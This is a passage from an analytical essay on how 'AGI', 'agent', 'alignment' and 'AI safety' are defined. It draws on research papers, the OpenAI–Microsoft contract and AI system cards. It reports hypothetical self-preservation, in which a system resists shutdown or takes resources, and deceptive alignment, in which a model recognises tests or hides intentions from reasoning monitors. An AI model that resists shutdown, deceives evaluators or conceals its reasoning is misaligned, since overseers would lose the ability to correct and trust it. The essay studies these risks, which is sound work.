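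An open stipulation can make this kind of dispute easier to examine. In autumn 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defined AGI, for one article, as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. Ethan Mollick, the entrepreneurship professor who wrote it, then gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a series of hard jobs and concluded that it "almost" met the definition. It designed six working games for a tiny keyboard that had no public instructions. When asked for original research, it found a good question and suitable public data, but its paper ran to 182 pages because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also failed to register its plans in advance, although he had asked it to.

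Mollick's definition set which evidence would count, and excluded physical work and dealing with people. He still had to examine the keyboard games and the paper to reach a verdict. The word "most" leaves room for argument about the total, but a reader who disagrees can say which task Mollick judged too harshly or left out.

### Who has moved the standard?

Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of making a high redefinition, like Edwards's speaker who would not call anyone a physician unless they could cure any illness in two minutes. The charge has some historical support. According to Musser, whenever a program mastered something that had seemed to require human intelligence, such as chess, Go or conversation, people in the field redefined intelligence to exclude machines.

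In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment that current language models already have general intelligence, and that critics hold machines to a standard they would never apply to a person. They reasoned that no person is perfect or an expert in every field, so general intelligence can't require either. They also pointed to GPT-4.5's success in Turing's game, a test proposed decades before such systems existed.

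The argument works against anyone who says that a model can't be intelligent because it makes mistakes. It is weaker against someone who points out that the model lacks a specific ability nearly every adult has. People with no knowledge of physics can still remember next week what a colleague told them today, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors scored long-term memory separately. A sceptic who never accepted Turing's game as sufficient is also not changing standards by rejecting it now.

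Revising a test can also be reasonable. Chess used to be a good test of intelligence because only intelligent beings could play it. Once a machine could play superbly and do nothing else, chess was no longer a sign of general ability, much as Armstrong's "small and black" stopped being a test for dogs when the child met a black rock. A critic who changes a test for this reason should say what the old one failed to measure and, ideally, say in advance what the new one could show.

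ARC Prize largely committed itself in advance. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's results, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It had still raised expectations. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that Chollet thought rapid gains on the test would represent real progress towards AGI. The gains came within months, and ARC Prize accepts that they are such progress. Marcus made an even clearer commitment. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten tasks and bet on whether AI would manage them. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no system had yet succeeded at any of them. The list may be too demanding for a definition of AGI, but Marcus can't make it harder without people noticing.

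The opposite charge is that companies have lowered the standard. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI has to work with a high degree of independence and do most of the work that people are paid for better than they do. Brockman didn't show that Astra meets that description before welcoming reporters to the AGI era. When they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman could fairly reply that he only called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the era had begun. But a claim is hard to test if the speaker falls back from the charter's description to a feeling when questioned, and people who read the headlines will still understand it in the stronger sense.

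By April 2026, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and the physicist who coined "artificial general intelligence" had both said, like OpenAI, that AGI was already here. Coining a term doesn't give someone lasting authority over its meaning or special knowledge of what current systems can do.

### When the definition was worth money

For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on the word "AGI". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it only technologies that fell short of AGI. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if AGI arrived. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for such a contract, since it doesn't say which jobs count or how to measure performance in them.

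The companies later adopted a financial test. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This is an operational definition, and it is clearer than the charter's. It would be absurd as an account of general intelligence, because it would include a narrow program that could earn that much by trading shares and exclude a system that could match any human mind but earn only half as much. But the investors were deciding when they had been paid enough, and a sum of money is a sensible measure of that.

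Under the original terms of its partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI apparently decided for itself whether it had reached AGI, although it stood to gain from saying yes. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until AGI (Microsoft, 2025), and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that OpenAI would also share its revenue until the panel verified AGI. If those terms had still applied in September 2026, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, a great deal of money would have depended on the answer.

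In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the procedure for applying it were unchanged, but on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract supports this reading. The full contract is private, and as Aguilera Briones points out, the companies have not said why they changed the terms or whether the panel still has a role.

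Like the Nix family's import duty, Microsoft's rights depended on what a word meant, so two lawyers could have agreed on everything Astra can do and still disagreed about whether it was AGI. The parties solved this problem by removing "AGI" from the terms that depended on it.

OpenAI's more recent claims tend to avoid the term as well. 24tv.ua's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI was now mostly smarter than the smartest scientists, which it hadn't been at the start of the year. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that in December he expected the company's next models to be the smartest thing known to humanity. "Smart" is no easier to test than "AGI". Checking either claim means asking what the models can do that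 scientists can't, and how often the models fail at what scientists find easy.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from autumn 2026, calls for limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, and for safety requirements at successive levels of capability. It suggests setting these levels using perplexity, "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. The figure depends on which texts the testers choose and how the model divides them into pieces, so laboratories would have to agree on both before comparing results. Even then, perplexity would only rank models against one another. To limit models relative to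 people, someone would still have to find out what a given perplexity lets a model do that a person can't, because calling the figure an IQ doesn't provide that information.

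## What does calling an AI system an agent commit one to?

In Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, anything with a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed counts as an agent, including a thermostat. But people who read that a company has released an "AI agent" are likely to imagine something that has aims and makes decisions.

The difference matters because some arguments about the dangers of AI apply only to systems that pursue goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions the worry that such systems may try to acquire resources and keep themselves running, because both help with many different goals. A travel-booking program can be called an agent because it takes actions, but that requires only the kind of agency a thermostat has. Pursuing goals in the sense these arguments need requires much more, so calling the program an agent does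 not show that it will resist being switched off.

Calling an AI system "only a tool" can also be a short cut, because denying that it is an agent doesn't settle what it can do. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes the philosopher Helen Steward's view that agency is incompatible with determinism. Someone who accepts this view might conclude that a program whose inputs determine every output can't be an agent. That conclusion wouldn't make the program any easier for engineers to switch off if it had copied itself onto a thousand computers.

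### Does treating it as having goals predict what it does?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises three ways of predicting what a system will do, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished. One can predict from the system's physical properties (the physical stance), from how it is designed to work (the design stance), or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and expecting it to do what they make sensible (the intentional stance). On Dennett's view, roughly, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is a useful way to understand it.

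Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C and the room is at 17°C. We can correctly predict that the thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it wants the room to be warmer. But anyone who knows that the device closes a switch below 20°C can make the same prediction without mentioning wants.

Suppose someone connects a language model to a browser and a payment card and asks it to book a trip to Oslo for under £300. If we treat the system as trying to book a cheap trip, we can predict that it will compare fares and try another airline if the first is full. Nobody can predict its next step by inspecting the model's billions of parameters, and knowing how engineers trained it helps only a little. The system qualifies as an agent to the extent that treating it as having a goal lets us predict what it does.

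In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measure. They define a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that one can predict its decisions well by assuming it is optimising for that outcome. A mouse that wanders randomly through a maze gets the minimum score for seeking cheese, and one that always takes the single best route gets the maximum.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that goal-directedness depends on how the observer describes the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering looks the same as searching. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that nothing is goal-directed towards an outcome it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard think it is sometimes unclear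 what counts as affecting an outcome. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

That conclusion is too strong for most practical purposes. An experimenter can replace the cheese with bread and see whether the mouse still runs. The test won't rule out every alternative description of the mouse's goal, just as more pointing won't rule out every translation of "gavagai", but it will rule out those that predict different behaviour in the cases we care about.

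### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues count something as an agent when it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would probably change its prices if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock stops the water without trying to, and it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

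They illustrate their test with a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that chooses left gets it with a probability of 0.30.

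The experimenter then changes how the world works and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. They also swap if the cheese stays on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip 75 per cent of the time. The mouse should then set off to the left to slide to the right.

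Further changes show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it should stop responding to the cheese's location too, because it was adapting only for the effects of its choice.

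Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, the agents must always choose the best policy available to them, which real mice don't always do, and the experimenter must be able to make the agents aware of each change.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most programs that learn from rewards, because the program stops adapting after training, but the training process would have produced a different program in a different environment. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022),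 by contrast, interprets a machine without considering how it came to exist.

The language model is also fixed after training, but people can tell it about changes. Suppose the airline's website announces that the "hold" button, which used to reserve a seat for free, now buys the ticket immediately. If the model reads this and then compares fares before pressing "hold", it has adapted to a change in what its action does. Whether a particular model would do this is an empirical question, and the answer could vary with the change.

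A critic might reply that the model's policy hasn't changed, because the same fixed function has received a different input. But one could say much the same of a person who reads the notice, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they adapt when someone informs them.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel and colleagues argue that disputes like this have no answer until someone specifies a frame of reference. They start from four conditions for agency, based largely on earlier work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

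- **It has a boundary.** One could take the thermostat to be just the sensor and switch, or include the heater.
- **It is the source of its own actions.** Causal tests for this depend on which variables the investigator includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own.
- **It has a goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves exactly as if that were its goal, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
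- **It adapts its behaviour to pursue the goal.** One can count any change in output as adaptation, or say that a fixed rule never adapts because it always gives the same output for the same input.

Since an agent must meet all four conditions, they conclude that whether something is an agent also depends on these choices.

Where one draws the boundary of the system matters for language models. The model by itself produces some text and stops, but the same model can work on a task for hours when it runs in a program that feeds back the results of its actions. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed so much for a related reason. People who disagree about whether "the model" is an agent should check that they are talking about the same system.

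The comparison with frames of reference in physics is less convincing. A passenger may be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and physicists have a rule for converting one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule, and they acknowledge that they lack a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof of their claim. Some of their choices also look like ordinary parts of a definition. Whether a tomato is a fruit depends on what "fruit" means, but that doesn't make being a fruit relative in the way speed is. If people agreed on what counts as a goal and as adaptation, they would disagree much less about thermostats.

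They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but suggest that one might choose the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour. By that standard, some frames are better than others. Saying that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock, for example, wouldn't help anyone predict where it will roll.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as follows:

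> goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement contains a random error. To find out how well the model could do, the researchers asked it separately to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose that towers built from random choices average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's average 18, and the model's average 17. The model's score is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

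The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, running each 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't bring them close to what it could have achieved.

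These scores concern only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that takes too few measurements may be pursuing another goal quite well. A high score also doesn't make something an agent in any rich sense, since a working thermostat would presumably score close to 1 because it does everything its sensor and switch allow.

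Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a map of a small maze in text form and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference to its performance. They then added keys, with about 100 runs in each condition:

| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
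|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| No door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

When there was no door, 75 per cent of the model's mistaken moves took it towards the key. One could say that the model has a second goal of collecting keys, or that it has learned from other games that keys are usually worth having. Both descriptions fit these results. One could test which is right by telling the model that picking up the key ends the game and seeing whether it still picks it up.

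Arghal and colleagues also trained programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is evidence that the model keeps track of what it needs to reach the goal, but a car's navigation system also stores the driver's position and destination.

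### Thin agents and rich agents

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that the AI industry benefits from moving between two senses of "agent". In the technical sense, an agent is a program that turns inputs into outputs, perhaps repeatedly or with a reward. In the everyday sense, an agent deliberates, forms intentions and may be morally responsible. They call a word strategically polysemous if someone benefits from keeping several of its related meanings in use, and they coin "glosslighting" for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while being able to deny having meant it.

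One of their examples is a Google page describing AI agents as software that can "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users", with reasoning, planning, memory and some autonomy. They say such a system is really a loop that generates text, uses tools, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. When speaking to the public, they would replace "agent" with "model wrapped in a control loop with memory, tools, and a task-selection policy".

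Their charge resembles Shackel's complaint about mottes and baileys, but it doesn't require anyone to intend to mislead. They hold speakers responsible for easily foreseeable misunderstandings, and don't think a footnote or scare quotes are enough to prevent them. This is a fair complaint about advertising. A headline about who is to blame when AI agents make mistakes can suggest that the software itself might be to blame, and so distract readers from the company that sold it.

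The thin usage also has a good defence, part of which LaCroix and colleagues accept. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have long used "agent" for anything that selects actions in response to its environment, and they do not mislead one another by doing so. They need a general word because the same mathematics can describe a robot, a mouse and a chess program, which makes the concept fruitful in Carnap's sense.

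LaCroix and colleagues are less convincing when they infer from the loop that the system only appears to show initiative, because a description of the parts doesn't settle what the whole can do. The travel-booking program is such a loop, and someone would still have to change the "hold" button to find out whether it adapts.

### The risk argument without the word "agent"

LaCroix and colleagues think that words like "agent" help to make stories about dangerous superintelligent machines seem plausible. One way to check is to ban the word, as Chalmers and Yudkowsky recommend, and see whether any argument remains. The argument about resources and survival can be put like this:

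1. The system chooses actions for their likely effects, and chooses differently if it learns that the effects have changed.
2. It keeps working towards an outcome over a long period and despite setbacks.
3. Staying switched on, or getting more money, computing power or access, would make that outcome more likely.
4. The system can work this out and has the means to act on it.
5. Neither its training nor the controls around it reliably prevent it from doing so.
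6. It will therefore sometimes stop people from switching it off, or take resources that nobody gave it.

None of the five premises requires consciousness, moral responsibility or undetermined choices, so someone who says the system is only a tool still has to explain which premise is false. A thermostat, for example, fails the first and fourth. Calling the system an agent requires evidence for all five, and being a model in a loop isn't enough.

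Researchers can test the first premise by changing what an action does, as in the mouse experiment. Everitt and colleagues tested something close to the second premise. They asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, made it collapse partway through, and checked whether the models started again. The third premise depends on the task, since a program that needs two minutes to book a flight gains nothing by running for another year. In a test relevant to the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door, but its instructions had explained what keys and doors do. Testers could make the useful step less obvious, for example by leaving a password where the system might find it.

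The fifth premise is the hardest to test because, although one failed trial would show that the safeguards aren't fully reliable, a thousand successful ones wouldn't show that they will work in untried situations. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with unwanted goals might behave well during an evaluation because doing so helps it achieve them. This is partly why they examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, though finding a rough map of a maze there is much easier than finding a plan to deceive evaluators.

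## Do researchers who say "alignment" mean the same thing?

Some researchers call an AI system "misaligned" if it would stop people from switching it off. Others use the word for a chatbot that invents a reference, or for a video site whose recommendations make its users angrier. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that these are different concepts, and that progress on one can be a setback for another. To be aligned is to be in line with something, so anyone who uses the word should say what they want to align and with what. Jha and colleagues find three main pairs of answers in the research literature.

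| Concept | What researchers want to align | With what | A system is misaligned if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour they can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions | its outputs are worse in any respect than the best possible ones |
| Social judiciousness | A system in use, together with its social setting | An outside standard, such as fairness | its outputs create, prolong or worsen a harmful social trend |
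| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very capable future systems | Goals that don't lead to a takeover | it works towards undesirable effects in the world |

Suppose a company trains a program to choose the job applicants its managers would have chosen. If the program nearly always agrees with the managers, it does well on task reliability. If the managers favoured men, that agreement also makes it fail on social judiciousness. Neither result has much to do with takeover avoidance. A more advanced system would fail on takeover avoidance if it chose applicants perfectly and fairly only to get access to the company's bank accounts.

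The definitions are broader than their names suggest. The definition for task reliability counts every imperfect system as misaligned, including a chess program that sometimes loses. The definition for takeover avoidance would include a video site that pursues outrage because it keeps people watching, although the site won't seize power. The examples show more clearly than the definitions what each group of researchers is worried about.

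### How the word spread

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines might overtake us and take control. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" only to around 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others used it in work on very advanced future systems, whose goals might conflict with ours. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) found no single accepted definition, though one that Christiano had proposed that year was gaining support.

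Christiano defines a system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. An assistant who buys you apples, wrongly believing that you want them, is therefore aligned with you. Learning more about your tastes would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. Christiano wanted a name for the problem of getting a system to try to help. He thought this problem was more urgent than making the system good at helping, and likely to need different techniques. In a later interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), he used the more specific name "intent alignment".

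Some of his readers objected that the definition excludes important problems from "alignment", such as working out what people really value and protecting those values from manipulation, and so makes them seem less pressing. Another objection was that it is hard to distinguish a system that is wrong about what you want from one that is pursuing something else. A machine that infers people's goals from their behaviour, but has a bad theory of how people behave, might pursue a goal that nobody has. You can often tell the difference by correcting the mistake. The mistaken assistant will buy oranges once you explain that you prefer them, whereas a system with another goal will carry on, unless it sees an advantage in seeming to cooperate.

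Christiano's definition doesn't match any of the three concepts exactly. It covers a well-meaning but clumsy system, which fails on task reliability, and a system that sincerely helps its operator rig an election, which fails on social judiciousness. It is closest to takeover avoidance, since a system trying to do what people want has no reason to take power from them. But a system trying to help a general carry out a coup would also count as aligned with the general.

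In 2022 OpenAI published a paper on InstructGPT, a language model it had trained to follow users' instructions. The paper observed that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and called such models "not aligned with their users". Jha and colleagues class this sense of alignment as a form of task reliability, because the standard is whether the model visibly behaves as its users or developers want.

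### From "aligned" to "safe"

Someone who has met both the older and the newer use of the word could easily reason like this:

1. An aligned AI has goals that are compatible with ours, so it won't try to take control from us.
2. The developers aligned this model by training it until it reliably followed its users' instructions.
3. So this model won't try to take control from us.

This argument has the same form as the city council's argument about affordable flats. The first step uses "aligned" as people did around 2016, and the second uses it as the InstructGPT paper did. Without the word, the argument is that this model won't try to take control because it followed instructions when its developers tested it. But a system with other goals might also follow instructions for as long as people could still correct it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Whether a particular model is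 like that is a question about the model, and saying that its developers "aligned" it doesn't answer that question.

A model that follows instructions may also follow a criminal's instructions. People can also undo some of the training later, as Betley and colleagues did when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. LaCroix and colleagues think the word "alignment" encourages people to expect too much, because it suggests moral harmony between machines and people, while developers measure something much narrower.

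The opposite mistake is also possible. A chatbot that invents a court case is misaligned in the InstructGPT paper's sense, but this isn't evidence that it has hidden goals.

### When fewer hallucinations are bad news

A language model hallucinates when it presents something it made up as fact. Reducing hallucination improves task reliability. It also helps with social judiciousness, because people who rely on the model will spread less misinformation. But Jha and colleagues argue that someone worried about an AI takeover might oppose reducing hallucination.

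Their reason is that the groups fear different things. Some harms come from incompetence, as when a medical program gives bad advice because it learned from unrepresentative patients, whereas a takeover would come from competence put to the wrong use. A model that understands the world more accurately may also understand its own situation more accurately. If it had harmful goals, it could then be better at recognising tests, deceiving its overseers, or deliberately doing badly to seem harmless. On this view, fewer hallucinations are welcome only if developers also take specific precautions.

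How serious this conflict is probably depends on how developers reduce hallucination. Teaching a model to admit when it doesn't know something needn't make it better at scheming, but teaching it more about the world, including how companies test models, might. Jha and colleagues propose the effect as a question for experiments and don't claim to have measured it. They point out that nobody could state the question while using "alignment" for both aims.

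They describe another conflict involving the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If developers train a model until that reasoning contains nothing objectionable, they may get what they asked for on every example they check. But they may also have taught the model to leave its intentions out of the text, which would make a dangerous plan harder to detect.

This is possible because tests for wanted behaviour and tests for unwanted behaviour cover different cases. "It does only what we want" and "it does nothing we don't want" are logically equivalent, but a developer who can check whether a model solves a fixed list of mathematical problems still can't list every way it might go wrong. Jha and colleagues give OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as an example of models that improved on wanted behaviour but got worse on unwanted behaviour, since both had higher hallucination rates than the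 company's earlier GPT-4.5.

They consider three objections to their view. The first is that a single ideal of alignment covers everyone's concerns, or else that people disagree only about values. They answer that if a change brings us closer to one ideal and further from another, no single ideal can include both. That doesn't follow. A drug may help the heart and damage the kidneys, but "health" still covers both organs, and doctors weigh the benefit against the harm. Their answer about values is better. Hardly anybody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it a low priority mostly do so because they find it implausible. They might also think that nothing done now would help. Those are disagreements about facts, and they would remain if everyone stopped using the word "alignment".

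Another objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some work serves more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness while doing little harm to the abilities that matter for task reliability. But even a measure that everyone supports, such as having outsiders test a model, requires a decision about what to test. An auditor who checks a model for demographic bias will learn nothing about whether it can copy itself to another computer, and the EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the concepts. Jha and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who think the ideals mostly agree. It would be fairer for both sides to share it, since a few examples of conflict don't show how common conflict is.

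The last objection is that a claim about competing concepts needs data, such as surveys of researchers or counts of keywords. Jha and colleagues reply that researchers must distinguish the concepts before they can count them. They cite a 2025 study which found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own group, and note that citations can't show whether the two groups' aims conflict. This defends their claim about conflicts well. But their claim that researchers use "alignment" in three main ways is about usage, so a survey could show that it leaves out an important use or exaggerates a minor one.

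### How broad should "AI safety" be?

"AI safety" is an even broader label, and people disagree about what it covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) treat this as a problem in conceptual engineering, asking which concept it would be best to have. They recommend counting a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems.

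Many researchers would say they already use the term this way. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice the field often treats work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Some organisations define AI safety by its concern with catastrophes that future systems might cause. Other writers treat it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and reduces hazards in things like machines and factories. This definition would exclude work that doesn't use engineers' methods.

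Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge these concepts by two criteria. A good concept should explain why the standard examples of AI safety research belong to one field, and using it should help reduce harm. The first criterion keeps them from defining a different field, and the second reflects the field's purpose.

On the first criterion, they point out that much of the field's central work consists of experiments on present models, such as studies of how a model computes its answers or whether a hostile user can trick it. This work has no special connection with catastrophe. The engineering concept, meanwhile, would exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power. The aim of reducing harm connects these kinds of research with each other and with work on social harms. For example, language models can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions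 because their training text contained both. The harm-reduction concept still excludes some research on AI and values, such as work on how AI could make new forms of political representation possible.

A defender of the catastrophic concept could reply that experiments on present models count when they help us prepare for future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that two papers could then report similar experiments, and only the one that mentioned future systems would qualify. But their own concept can also treat similar experiments differently, because it classifies research by its aim. An experiment that a company ran to reduce harm would count as AI safety, but the same experiment run to improve sales would not.

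For the second criterion, they imagine three research communities. The first funds the work it expects to reduce harm the most and sends governments the experts who know most about reducing harm. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. They conclude that the first community would do best, because the other two rule out some useful projects and experts in advance. They add that a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules that would make its current products safer.

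This comparison almost guarantees its result, because the unrestricted community is defined as the one that chooses projects by how much harm they will prevent. Giving "AI safety" a broad meaning wouldn't create such a community. Funders might instead favour harms they can measure this year, such as wrongly rejected loan applications, over disasters that haven't happened. The best argument for a narrower concept is therefore that it reserves some people and money for a danger that has no victims yet and whose probability nobody can estimate well. Specialists may also need one another, because methods for finding errors in a biased face-recognition system may not work on a system that tries to conceal its errors.

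Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that research on catastrophes would lose support. They say it would lose only its automatic priority and would keep its funding if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it doesn't. Their answer is right for funders who can compare a measured bias with a disputed chance of disaster. Finding out how real funders would behave would require studying what happened when institutions broadened or narrowed the label.

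The two papers make conflicting recommendations. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and don't want AI companies to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Jha and colleagues want separate tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment research, and even separate conferences. A conference could largely satisfy both recommendations by accepting all the papers and sending each to reviewers who know its subject. Medicine, for example, is a broad field with a common purpose, but its papers still go to reviewers in the relevant specialty.

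### What an alignment score measures

AI companies already publish ratings of how aligned their models are. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In the card, Anthropic rates Sonnet 5 as better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but not as good as recent models from its more capable Opus and Mythos lines.

The measures in such a report serve as an operational definition of "alignment". For Sonnet 5, they include how well the model follows Anthropic's written principles, whether it resists misuse, whether it takes risky actions on its own initiative, how often it hallucinates, and whether it flatters users. Anthropic also drew on reports from trial users, monitoring inside the company, a review of training data, and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The rating therefore mixes all three concepts that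 Jha and colleagues distinguish. Hallucination mainly concerns task reliability, misuse concerns social judiciousness, and risky actions that nobody asked for are closest to the concerns of people worried about a takeover.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, puts hallucinations and alignment in separate chapters. The alignment chapter covers matters such as obeying restrictions, deceiving users and behaving differently during tests. If a model stopped inventing references but didn't otherwise change, its alignment results would improve under Anthropic's headings and stay the same under OpenAI's. Two laboratories with different tests may be measuring different things under one name, which is also the problem with Bridgman's view of length.

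In Anthropic's audit, other AI models do much of the testing and judging of a model's behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.05 for cooperating with misuse, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. If one model scores much lower than another on the same tests, that is evidence that it will misbehave less in similar situations, which is useful to anyone choosing between them.

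A better-aligned model can still be more dangerous, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. According to *Section 4a*, another summary of the same report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but judged that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Suppose an old model does something harmful in 10 of every 10,000 tasks, at an average cost of £100 each time, and a new one does so in 2 of every 10,000, at an average cost of £10,000. Over 10,000 tasks, the old model causes £1,000 of damage and the new one causes £20,000. Anthropic made similar claims in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5. It called the model "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", and *Claude Opus 5*, a post on the AI blog thezvi, quotes the company's judgement that the risk was very low but higher than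 for models before Mythos Preview.

The tests may not measure even the frequency of misbehaviour correctly. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic report, raises three doubts. Reading a model's written reasoning won't reveal anything the model leaves out of it. Models may recognise tests more often than the testers think. And if the judges come largely from the same family of models, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some of the report's conclusions are more confident than the methods allow, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. There is some direct evidence for the second doubt. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports Anthropic's finding that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly when it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

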